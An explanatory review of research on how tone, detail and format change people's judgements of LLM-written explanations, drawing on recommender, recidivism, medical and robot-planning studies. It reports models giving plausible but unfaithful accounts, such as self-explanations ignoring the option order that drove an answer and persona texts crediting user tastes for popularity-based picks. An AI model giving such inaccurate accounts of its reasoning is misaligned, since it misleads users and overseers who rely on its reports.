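# How tone, level of detail and format affect people's judgements of machine-generated explanations

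## What is varied and what is judged

A machine-generated explanation is text that a computer produces to tell people why a system gave a certain output, or why an answer or a plan is right. Online shops have long attached explanations to their recommendations, usually in fixed wording. A typical example, given in *Impact of Tone-Aware Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Okoso, Koide and colleagues, 2024), is the notice that users with similar preferences also bought an item. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead write the same reasons formally or casually, in a line or a page, as a paragraph or a list. Designers therefore have to choose a tone, level of detail and format, and their choice may change how people judge the explanation.

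Often another system makes the decision and the language model only explains it. The other system may be a recommender, a program that scores a borrower's risk, or a planner that works out a robot's next actions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and explains it with a row of numbers: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. Each number estimates how far one fact about the patient pushed the recommendation up or down. A nurse or doctor wants to know why the change makes clinical sense, which a language model can explain in writing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that such narratives may omit things, read too much into the numbers or invent causes.

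A language model can also justify its own answer, and researchers call this justification a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a school sum in which John has five apples and gives two away. The model answers "3" and sets out the subtraction in numbered steps.

### Tone, level of detail and format

Tone is the style of the wording, such as formal, casual, authoritative, humorous or empathic. Okoso and colleagues include both word choice and grammar in tone, and describe each tone by its typical features. For example, a formal text avoids contractions, while a humorous one uses puns, exaggeration and unexpected twists.

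Level of detail is the amount of information in an explanation. In *Is More Always Better?* (2022), Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues vary it along two scales from earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. Length is separate from level of detail, since an explanation can get longer without adding information. Format is whether the explanation is arranged as a paragraph, a bullet list, numbered steps or a diagram.

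Suppose a bank's fraud filter stops a card payment, and the customer wants to know why. A formal, brief explanation in prose might run:

> The bank has stopped this payment. The amount is much larger than your usual payments, and the shop is in a country where you have not used the card before.

In a casual tone:

> We've stopped this payment. It's way more than you normally spend, and you've never used your card in that country before.

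With more detail:

> The bank has stopped this payment. The amount, €640, is far above your average of €45, and the shop is in Portugal, where you have not used the card before. The amount accounted for about two thirds of the risk score and the country for the rest.

And as a list:

> The bank has stopped this payment for two reasons:
> - The amount is much larger than your usual payments.
> - The shop is in a country where you have not used the card before.

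Even in this small example, the separation is not quite complete. The casual version changes "the bank" to "we", which presents the decision as made by people. The detailed version is twenty words longer than the brief one, so a reader who dislikes it may dislike the figures or merely the length. The figures and the length are confounded, meaning that they vary together and nobody can tell their effects apart. When a language model rewrites the text to follow a style instruction (the part of a prompt that asks for a tone, level of detail or format), the content can change much more.

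### Seven aims, and how they conflict

Whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for explanations in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012). Later studies of recommender systems, including those of Okoso and Chatti, have kept the list, and Tintarev (2023) presented it unchanged in an inaugural lecture.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
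|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy something |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

These aims can conflict. An explanation that leads someone to watch a film they will not enjoy is persuasive but ineffective. A full list of a camera's features may help a buyer choose better but makes the choice slower. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works. An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may help somebody choose, even if the system picked the film only because similar users had liked it. Okoso and colleagues call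 such texts justifications, as opposed to explanations of the model.

Researchers can ask people about an aim or measure it. For effectiveness, they can ask users whether an explanation helps them tell how well they will like a film. The answer gives perceived effectiveness, which Tintarev and Masthoff suspect of overlapping with satisfaction. They prefer a measure by Bilgic and Mooney, in which a user rates the film from the explanation alone, watches it, and rates it again. The measure is the gap between the ratings:

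Rating before − rating after

A gap near zero means the explanation gave an accurate picture of the film, a positive gap means it oversold it, and a negative gap means it undersold it. A warmer tone could easily increase agreement that the explanation "helps" while widening the gap. Perceived quality is the general term for readers' ratings of an explanation's clarity, trustworthiness or persuasiveness.

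### Fit to the request and fit to the reader

Readers can also judge whether an explanation's style is the right one. Style alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values, is how well the style fits what somebody requested (instruction match) or wants (preference match). If the bank's prompt asks for a casual tone and the model writes in one, the instruction match is good. The preference match is still poor if the customer is stranded abroad without a working card and finds the tone flippant. Anyone can assess instruction match by comparing the text with the prompt, but assessing preference match requires the reader's judgement.

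Experimenters use a separate measure, called a manipulation check, to test whether readers perceive the intended difference between versions. If readers cannot tell a formal message from a casual one, equal ratings for the two are very weak evidence about how tone affects their judgements.

Personalisation, or fitting an explanation to a person or group, causes similar trouble because the designer and the reader may disagree about whether it has happened. A reader can miss that a system has drawn on their history, or think a generic text was written just for them. *It Is All in the Name* (2016), a study of advertising, concluded that personalised messages have stronger effects on people who are aware of the personalisation, though the added attention prompted negative thoughts as well as positive ones. Personalisation is also not always useful. In Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments with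 films and cameras, it made explanations less effective, though it may have pleased users more.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to provide.

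Agarwal and colleagues give a smaller example. A model had to classify the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as implausible (option A) or plausible (option B). It chose B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it again chose B, which now meant implausible, with the explanation that midfielders do not usually take throws. Either explanation could seem reasonable on its own, but neither refers to the position of the options, which seems to have determined the model's choice.

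Readers' ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood a model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They argue that better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although none of the highlights had anything to do with how the system worked.

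When a friendlier tone or a tidier list raises readers' ratings, the explanation has become more plausible, but its faithfulness may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Plausibility also varies with the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed.

Checking faithfulness requires other methods. When a model puts another system's output into words, someone can compare the text with the scores the model was given. This comparison will catch an invented cause, but it cannot establish that the scores are faithful to the system. Self-explanations have no such scores to check against. The usual tests alter the input or the explanation and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these tests suit language models, because a missing comma can change a model's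 answer. This objection also partly applies to the throw-in case.

### What theory predicts

The best-known rule about how much to say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he held that people in conversation expect one another to observe certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice placed brevity under a separate maxim, manner, because it concerns how a thing is said, so he already distinguished too much information from too many words. He was unsure about the ban on excess information. Surplus information might merely waste time, but it might also raise side issues or mislead hearers into looking for a point in it.

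For explanations, the maxim predicts that ratings rise with detail until readers have what they need, and then level off or fall. The turning point should depend on the reader's purpose. A customer who just wants the payment to go through needs less detail than one who means to contest the filter's decision. It would count against the maxim if ratings kept rising as irrelevant facts were added, or if readers with quite different purposes all preferred the same amount of detail. The researcher has to decide in advance how much each purpose requires, or any result will fit the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the maxims can also conflict, so that a speaker may have to say either less than the hearer wants or more than the evidence supports. A model instructed to give more detail may be in that position.

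Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Schwarz et al. (2021) review several decades of experiments and conclude that people treat the feeling of ease as information about the message. A claim that is easy to process feels more familiar, more coherent and more widely shared, and so seems truer. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements that placed a city in a country. They judged statements true more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out well on the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue.

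If this carries over to explanations, plain sentences and a clear layout should make the same reasons seem truer. The prediction is wrong if readers find one version easier to read but don't believe it more. However, according to Schwarz et al., the effect shrinks or disappears when people realise that the ease has an irrelevant source, such as the typeface, or when something prompts them to think analytically. The effect is stronger when the same person reads both easy and difficult material, so experiments that show each reader several styles should find larger effects than those that show only one.

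The tendency to judge easily read statements true can reverse. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants began to judge easily read statements false after a series of trials where such statements tended to be false. The paper adds that most such work used isolated statements or headlines. It is still an assumption that the findings extend to an explanation of several paragraphs.

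Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, holds that working memory has a limited capacity and that a task demanding too much of it hampers learning (de Jong, 2009, *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*). The load comes partly from the material and partly from its presentation. These parts add up, so clumsy presentation should do the most damage when the material is already hard. Numbered steps should therefore improve readers' understanding more for a complicated explanation than for a simple one, whatever readers say they like. Equal benefits for simple and complicated material would count against the theory, as would readers understanding an overloaded explanation just as well as a lean one.

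All three accounts are consistent with readers disliking an explanation that has too much in it, so that finding cannot be used to choose between them. To distinguish them, a study would have to vary the reader's purpose, test comprehension, or tell readers that the typeface caused their difficulty. The theories are less informative about tone. Grice mentions politeness only to distinguish it from the conversational maxims, and fluency is relevant to tone mainly because familiar wording is easier to read.

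### Kinds of evidence

Analyses of generated text compare what a model writes under different style instructions. They can show whether anything besides the style changed, but not how readers judge the text. In controlled experiments, people rate the different versions. If the versions differ only in style and the difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, it can be attributed to style.

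Tests of decisions measure what people do with an explanation. Researchers mix correct and incorrect outputs and count how often participants accept the incorrect ones, which is called overreliance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports both whether users detected wrong answers and how helpful they found each type of explanation, so readers can compare the two.

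Votes on chatbots come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. The votes show what users choose outside a laboratory, but nobody has controlled how the answers differ. Analysts therefore estimate a style coefficient, which measures how much a feature such as length shifts the votes when the other measured features stay fixed. Unmeasured features can still distort this estimate. Some researchers replace human readers with a model judge, a language model that rates texts. It can rate thousands of explanations cheaply, but its scores are evidence about readers only to the extent that somebody has compared them with readers' own scores.

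## What else changes when a model is asked for another style

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, based on the prompt and what it has already written, and then picks one. A style instruction changes the prompt and so shifts these probabilities throughout the text. The same probabilities determine both tone and content, so an instruction about tone can also change which facts the text states. When a prompt asks for formality, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever went with formality in the texts it learned from, such as longer words, longer sentences and more careful claims.

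Researchers can also intervene inside the model, but this too usually changes more than they intend. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found numerical features corresponding to concepts in three open models, and turned single features up or down while the model wrote. They caution that such steering is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features.

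Some of the connections are a matter of arithmetic. The usual measures of reading difficulty use only the length of sentences and words. Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means an easier text, is:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

If a formal rewrite of a 100-word text replaces twenty one-syllable words with two-syllable ones, its Flesch reading-ease score drops by about 17 points, even though the text has the same number of words and gives the same reasons. The related Flesch–Kincaid grade formula uses the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word, but expresses the result in years of American schooling.

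Another reason claims change is that hedges, intensifiers and jokes have meanings, so a model can hardly add them without altering what the text asserts. If the prompt also limits the length, the model may have to drop a fact to make room for a joke.

### One risk assessment in five tones

Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, asked the model GPT-4o to estimate how likely defendants in a Florida dataset were to reoffend within two years, and to give its reasons in about 50 words. The model then rewrote each explanation in five tones. The instructions supplied a definition of the tone, asked for about 50 words again and told the model to leave the content unchanged. The paper prints the rewrites for one defendant, a 51-year-old with one earlier adult offence who now faces a charge of drink-driving. They differ in how they describe the risk:

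| Version | Overall risk | Effect of the drink-driving offence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "relatively low risk" | "does elevate the risk slightly" |
| Neutral | "low risk" | "slightly elevates the risk" |
| Formal | "relatively low risk" | "does moderately elevate the risk" |
| Authoritative | "low recidivism risk" | "marginally elevates the risk" |
| Casual | "isn't likely to re-offend much" | "does bump up the risk a bit" |
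| Humorous | "more into knitting than committing crimes" | "adds a sprinkle of risk" |

The formal version describes a moderate increase and the neutral version a slight one, so the formal version makes the offence look worse. The casual version could mean that the person will reoffend rarely, which is different from probably not reoffending at all. The humorous version invents a knitting hobby, calls the earlier offence a "hiccup" and says the defendant is more likely to be napping than reoffending. Nobody will take the knitting literally, but it still presents the defendant as a harmless old person, which the original does not. The five rewrites run from 31 to 40 words, so length is not the main problem.

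The definitions of the tones probably caused some of these changes. Okoso and colleagues defined formal tone partly as "cautious expression" and authoritative tone as "confident and assertive language". A model cannot make a text more assertive without making some of its claims more certain. In another of their examples, cancelling student debt "can reduce" graduates' financial stress in the neutral text and "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative text. For tones like these, researchers have to decide whether certainty belongs to the tone or to the content before they can say what varying the tone alone would mean.

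The neutral version is also an imperfect baseline, because making a text neutral can remove content. One of the original texts advertises an invented film and praises its "breathtaking direction" and "powerful score". The neutral rewrite just names the director and the composer. Removing the praise also removes reasons to watch the film, and people who prefer a livelier version may be responding to those reasons.

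Okoso and colleagues describe the versions as identical in content, but they report no check of the rewrites. To see what this does to a comparison, let R(tone, claim) be the average rating of a text with a given tone and a given claim about the offence, and ignore all the other differences. A comparison of the formal and neutral texts measures

R(formal, "moderately") − R(neutral, "slightly")

which is the sum of two effects:

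- the effect of tone, R(formal, "slightly") − R(neutral, "slightly")
- the effect of the claim, R(formal, "moderately") − R(formal, "slightly")

Estimating either effect separately would require participants to read a formal text that says "slightly", and none did. The experiment can therefore estimate only the sum of the two effects. Assigning readers to the versions at random doesn't solve this, because it makes the groups of readers similar but doesn't remove the differences between the texts. Recruiting more readers only makes the estimate of the sum more precise.

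The combined effect of the tone and the altered claims is still useful to a designer choosing between two prompts, since users will get both, but it isn't evidence about the effect of formality alone.

### Explanations written for different readers

Some systems are designed to change the content. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each case, the explanations for all three kinds of reader are based on the same structured record, which holds the prediction, the patient's data and a score for how far each factor pushed the prediction up or down. One language-model agent plans the explanation, a second writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back up to twice.

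The resulting texts differ in almost everything Musicco and colleagues measured. In the last two columns below, a score of 1 means the text fully agrees with the record, according to a language model that extracted the claims.

| Reader | Words | Reading grade | Agreement on patient data | Agreement on direction of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 162 | 12.09 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Clinician | 151 | 17.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
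| Data scientist | 232 | 15.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The patient versions score zero on the data because they leave out the figures by design. They also list the reasons in a different order. Factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, move up by an average of 0.62 places, and factors such as age move down by 0.31.

The 0.70 for direction is more worrying. It may partly reflect vague wording, but some drafts were wrong. One draft, explaining to a stroke patient "why the model said that", listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons, although both had pushed the prediction the other way. The checking agent caught this error.

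If patients prefer their version to the one for data scientists, the cause could be the easier sentences, the missing numbers or the emphasis on things they can change. All three may be sensible choices for patients, but together they make the texts unsuitable for measuring the effect of reading difficulty.

Musicco and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, a single prompt that names the intended reader. With the Qwen model, the text for patients was easier to read than the text for data scientists (grade 12.79 against 14.07), but with Gemma it was harder (10.35 against 8.54). The readability formula may partly explain this, because short statements about attribution scores count as easy reading whether or not a patient knows what an attribution score is.

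There is little evidence on how people received XstrAI's texts. Five people from each audience rated the explanations meant for them. On a five-point scale, patients gave 4.2 for how well they understood the explanation but only 3.0 for trust, while clinicians gave 4.7 and 4.1. No group rated a generic version or one meant for another audience, so we can't tell from these scores whether the adaptation helped. Three model judges compared XstrAI with other systems and ranked it first for patients and clinicians, but third for data scientists, behind two versions of the simple prompt. The judges agreed poorly about the clinicians' texts.

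### When the text does not match the request

A style instruction can also change a text less than the experimenter intended. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) gave four open models tasks such as checking health claims and spotting hate speech. They told the models to explain each answer in three sentences to a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade student. These levels correspond to Flesch readability scores of below 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80 and above 80, respectively. The measured difficulty generally moved in the requested direction, but over a much narrower range than requested, and many explanations for neighbouring levels were hard to tell apart.

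Readers could not tell the requested levels apart either. Five annotators with training in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 of the hate-speech explanations and tried to name the level requested for each. They were right 23.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four levels.

The annotators' quality ratings barely varied across the four reading levels. Average coherence was between 2.94 and 3.03 on a four-point scale for every level. The averages were highest for the middle-school prompt, by a few hundredths of a point, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that readers favour roughly high-school difficulty. Annotators rated Mistral's explanations most coherent at middle-school level and Llama 3's at college level. Agreement among the annotators was close to zero. These results don't show that readers are indifferent to reading level, because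 the annotators could not distinguish the levels of the texts they were comparing.

Asking the models to write for a particular audience may also have affected their answers. On one collection of abusive posts, Llama 3's accuracy fell steadily from 60.6% when it explained its answers to a college student to 55.6% when it explained them to a sixth-grader. Two other models showed the same decline, though Hsu and colleagues had to discard many of those models' answers on some datasets because of formatting errors. The other tasks showed no such pattern, and there was only one run, so the decline may be due to chance. If it is real, the simpler explanations sometimes supported different answers than the more advanced ones did.

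A model can change the format of a text without being asked to. For *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which a robot and a person inspected computer parts together. A program compared the sessions in pairs and produced 153 comparisons at each of three levels of detail, all in very stilted prose. A language model then had to shorten and simplify each comparison while keeping its meaning. It did this well on average, and cut the most detailed comparisons from 1,789 words to 132.

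The prompt did not mention format, and the model usually wrote one paragraph. It sometimes wrote a short summary followed by bullet points, but only at the two higher levels of detail, and somewhat more often at the highest. An experimenter who used these texts to compare levels of detail would therefore also be comparing paragraphs with lists. One explanation was a list of 941 words with a Flesch score of −147, while the next lowest score was 56. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found it by reading through the output, and they advise others to do the same.

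Their automatic check would not have been enough to show that the meaning had stayed the same. It compared how often each word occurred in the two texts and gave average similarities between 0.71 and 0.87. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so this measure would score them as identical.

### More natural and less accurate

Templates avoid these problems by putting data into fixed sentences, but the result tends to be stiff. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared template answers with model-written ones in 20 short dialogues about loan decisions and diabetes risk. In each dialogue, a user asked about a prediction and received a template answer. A GPT model then wrote an alternative. It was told to be conversational and to use only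 the information in the prompt. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Experts: template | Experts: model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both experts and laypeople found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. On factual correctness, experts strongly favoured the templates, while laypeople slightly favoured the model. The paper's abstract reports that laypeople found the model's answers more accurate, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42). A safer conclusion is that laypeople did not notice the loss of accuracy that experts saw.

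The experts complained mainly about explanations that required the model to interpret a chart of how much each factor mattered. They rated the model 2.35 on these, compared with 4.55 for the template. When the prompt contained the relevant medical or financial knowledge as text, they found the model as accurate as the template. Feustel and colleagues had flipped the chart's axis to make it easier for laypeople, and the model sometimes read the bars the usual way despite being told otherwise. Laypeople still preferred the model's answers when it had to interpret the chart.

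One reason for caution is that even the three most consistent raters in each group barely agreed on factual correctness. Some of the charts also failed to display. The templates were sometimes technical and badly phrased, so the comparison wasn't only between fixed and generated text. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, because conversational wording made the answers more convincing to people who could not spot the mistakes.

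Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026), in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, came closer to isolating a style instruction. They had models explain music and film recommendations under four kinds of prompt:

- a minimal prompt with only the item and a sentence about how the recommender works
- a context-rich prompt that adds the user's profile, tastes and recent choices
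- a reasoning prompt with the same context, in which the model analyses the user's preferences before it writes
- a persona prompt with the same context, in which the model writes as a critic for a personalised newsletter

The persona and context-rich prompts give the model the same facts, so any difference between their results comes from the instruction to write as a critic. On a five-point scale, that instruction raised persuasiveness by 0.30 for music and 0.27 for films, but lowered transparency by 0.07 and 0.12. The differences in accuracy did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the model that had also written the main set of explanations, so human readers may not see the same trade-off.

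The model was given the same facts but did not report the same reasons. One of the recommenders suggested popular items to everybody. The template gave this as the reason and scored 2.76 for accuracy on music. The persona version linked the items to the user's tastes and scored 4.62, even though those tastes had played no part in the recommendation. Oshchepkov and Tommasel defined accuracy as consistency with the user's known preferences, so a text could score highly by describing the user correctly while giving a false account of why the item appeared.

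### What a handful of texts can show

Even if a rewrite kept every claim intact, one formal text would not represent formality in general, because it might contain an awkward phrase or an unusually good example. An experiment in which 500 people read one formal text and 500 read one casual text has many readers but only one text for each tone.

Suppose an experiment uses *m* texts per tone and *n* different readers for each text. The uncertainty in a tone's average rating, expressed as a variance, is

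(variance between texts) / *m* + (variance between readers) / (*m* × *n*)

Adding readers reduces only the error that comes from differences between readers. If the average ratings of texts in the same tone have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, then with one text per tone, the estimated difference between two tones has a standard error of at least 0.42 points, however many people take part. With 20 texts per tone, that minimum falls to about 0.1.

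In their recidivism experiment, Okoso and colleagues used explanations for 30 defendants and rewrote each one in every tone. This is better than using one text per tone because it averages out accidental differences in wording, but it does not remove a shift that the prompt causes every time. For example, if a tone definition that mentions caution tends to produce the word "moderately", 30 texts will contain the same bias as one.

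Analysts can also overlook how few texts or people they have. Feustel and colleagues tested their results as if about 125 expert ratings of each kind of answer were independent, although the ratings came from nine people judging 20 dialogues. The gap for the chart explanations is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the p-values for the experts make those results look more certain than they are.

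An explanation's wording also varies by chance. Models usually pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely ones. The same prompt can therefore produce "slightly" in one run and "moderately" in another. Oshchepkov and Tommasel generated each explanation once, at a temperature of 0.7, and list this as a limitation. In the robot study, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues report two different average lengths for explanations at the highest level of detail, 132 words in one place and 121 in another, for the same method and the same 153 pairs. They do not explain the difference, which may come from separate runs or from something else.

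Changing the model can matter more than changing the style. When Musicco and colleagues gave Gemma and Qwen the same prompt for a generic explanation, Gemma produced 167 words at grade 10.8 and Qwen produced 215 words at grade 14.8. That four-grade gap is larger than the one between XstrAI's texts for patients and data scientists. Developers regularly replace their models, so an instruction that produces suitable texts one year may not the next. How prompts rank against each other may be more stable. Oshchepkov and Tommasel repeated their work with Llama and Gemma models and report that the prompts kept the same order of quality, although the same judge did all the scoring.

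Most of these experiments used models that are long outdated. Current models may be better at changing the tone without changing the claims, but testing this would require checking new texts from them.

### Separating style from content

Statisticians study this difficulty under the name "texts as treatments". *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of features in a text *X*. The treatment feature *T* is the property of interest, for example 1 if the text is formal and 0 if not. The confounding features *U* are all the other properties of *X* that influence the reader's response. In the paper's application to biographies of political candidates, length is one confounding feature. Researchers can observe *T* but do not know *U*, and the two may be correlated.

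One remedy is to measure the text's other features and adjust for them. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) gives an overview of work in which a generative model produces or reproduces the texts, and researchers use the model's internal numerical representation of each text in the analysis. Later work extends the method to sequences of features and their positions, which might suit a long explanation that opens warmly and turns technical.

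Adjustment runs into a dilemma, which Feldman and colleagues explain clearly. To estimate the effect of formality, an analyst needs formal and informal texts that are otherwise alike. In symbols, for every description *x* of a text, the chance of being formal must satisfy

0 < P(*T* = 1 | *x*) < 1

A detailed numerical description of a text records whether the text is formal. The probability of formality given that description is then always 0 or 1, so no formal text has a comparable informal one. A cruder description avoids this problem but misses some confounding features. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove whatever predicts the treatment (here, formality) from the description, then adjust for what remains. In simulations using real texts and artificial outcomes, this gave much better estimates than adjusting for the full description.

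No such method can separate the effects of two features that always change together. If every formal version says "moderately" and every neutral one says "slightly", we cannot tell from the data whether the formality or the choice of adverb affected readers' judgements. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024), which uses a language model to rewrite texts, likewise warns that bias in the generated text can affect whether a rewrite isolates the intended variable.

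Improving the texts therefore helps more than refining the analysis. In the recidivism example, an experimenter could change one word by hand to make a formal text that says "slightly", and another to make a neutral text that says "moderately". With all four combinations, the experimenter could measure the effects of tone and claim separately. This works when the experimenter knows which claim has changed. Somebody therefore has to compare the versions claim by claim, checking the stated size and certainty of each effect and whether anything is new.

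Automatic checks catch only some of these changes. The measures that Musicco and colleagues used would catch a wrong figure or a reversed direction, but not the change from "slightly" to "moderately", because both mean that the offence raises the risk. They would also miss the knitting, because they check only for factors that the record contains.

*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) describes a more systematic approach for large sets of texts. It is designed for randomised trials in which the text is the outcome, so it is well suited to testing the effects of a style instruction. A language model reads some of the texts from two groups and suggests how the groups differ. People then label texts the model has not used, to test whether those differences are real. The separate texts are needed because a model can always find some difference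 in the ones it has read. Applied to explanations, the method could show, for example, whether formal versions tend to describe risks as larger, and how much of the overall difference such findings explain.

Manipulation checks test whether readers recognise the intended change in style. They would have shown that readers could not recognise the reading levels in the study by Hsu and colleagues. But readers can recognise that a text is formal and still be responding to the word "moderately". It helps to also ask them about things that are supposed to stay the same, such as how much the offence raises the risk. If the answers differ between versions, the content has probably changed along with the tone.

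Finally, to know what produced the texts, other researchers need the full prompt with its definitions of each tone, the exact model and date, the temperature, and the number of outputs the experimenters discarded or edited. Feustel and colleagues name their model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another, so readers can't be sure which one made the mistakes with the charts. The texts themselves are even more useful, because researchers can still check them after the model is no longer available. Readers can see the change from "slightly" to "moderately" only because Okoso and colleagues printed their examples.

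## A study that varied all three for robot task plans

In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied tone, level of detail and format, whereas researchers who set out to vary one attribute of an explanation often change others by accident. They built COMPASS, which explains plans for teams of robots and people and picks a style for each reader. They asked 32 people to judge some of its explanations, and five others to guess who each explanation was for.

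The study uses two test cases, one from agriculture and one set on a building site with ten rooms, three robots and a human worker. On the building site, robots lay the foundations and do the finishing work, the worker installs the electrics, and either the worker or a robot can do the plumbing. Each task has a cost, a duration and a probability of success. A conventional planning program searches for plans with at least a 95% chance of completing the whole job.

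The planner usually finds several good plans, because cheaper plans tend to be less likely to succeed. The Pareto front is the set of plans that can't be made cheaper without becoming riskier, or safer without costing more. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has to summarise the plan, explain the Pareto front and present the best solution on it. In *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?*, the lead researcher, Vazquez (2026), explains that the style is adapted because an AI expert wants to know the probability of success, a site manager cares about costs and deadlines, and a worker just needs to know what to do next.

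### Thirty-six explanations of one plan

The prompt for the explanation has four blanks, which COMPASS fills from a short menu:

| Blank | Options |
|---|---|
| Reader | AI expert; domain expert in finance or administration; non-expert |
| Level of detail | High detail, "long answer"; concise summary, "short answer" |
| Tone | Precise, technical and formal; casual, conversational and simple, with examples if needed |
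| Format | Step-by-step list; single paragraph; bullet points |

Three readers, two levels of detail, two tones and three formats give 36 combinations. Gemini wrote one explanation for each combination in each of the two cases, 72 in all.

Some of these options mix several attributes. The level of detail changes together with the length, and the casual tone option invites the model to add examples, which changes the content. The paragraph option specifies a paragraph "as a summary", so six of the 36 prompts combine high detail with a summary. The instructions about the reader also affect the content, since they tell the model to focus on cost for domain experts and to use analogies for non-experts. Half of the prompts for non-experts combine simple terms with a technical tone.

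Vázquez and colleagues do not report checking whether the 36 explanations of a plan agreed on the facts. Vázquez treats such checking as an open problem, because many automatic checks compare a text with a reference text, and a newly generated plan has no reference text.

Mistakes can also enter before the explanation is written, because COMPASS uses a language model to turn a written description of the site into input for the planner. For 20 variants of the construction case, the planner found workable plans from all 20 files written by DeepSeek-V3.2, but from only four of GPT-5's and four of Gemini's. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete descriptions, such as one in which nobody on the site could do the finishing work. DeepSeek worked from the same descriptions, so it may have filled the gaps with assumptions, in which case even a clear explanation would describe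 a plan for a slightly different site.

### How the system picks a style

COMPASS chooses its options with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions when some relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts are the reader's levels of attention and understanding. Vázquez and colleagues assume that a separate program is available to predict these, perhaps from eye movements, heart rate or the way the reader uses the software, but they did not build one.

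Since predictions can be wrong, the model works with probabilities. Suppose the program correctly predicts low attention for 24% of readers and wrongly predicts it for another 6%, whose attention is high. The probability that a prediction of low attention is right is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 80%.

The system then calculates a utility for each option:

utility = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

Here *r* estimates how often readers with the same profile accept explanations that use the option:

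r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 give an option with no feedback a starting value of one half. The factor κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's hidden state, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. Because the system only has probabilities for the hidden state, it uses the average κ across the possible states.

The exponent comes from prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses. It makes improvements count slightly more when an option is unpopular. Raising acceptance from 20% to 30% adds 1.56 to the utility of a well-matched option, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 1.34. The 5 represents the idea that a poor explanation is better than none, but it doesn't affect the choice because every option receives it.

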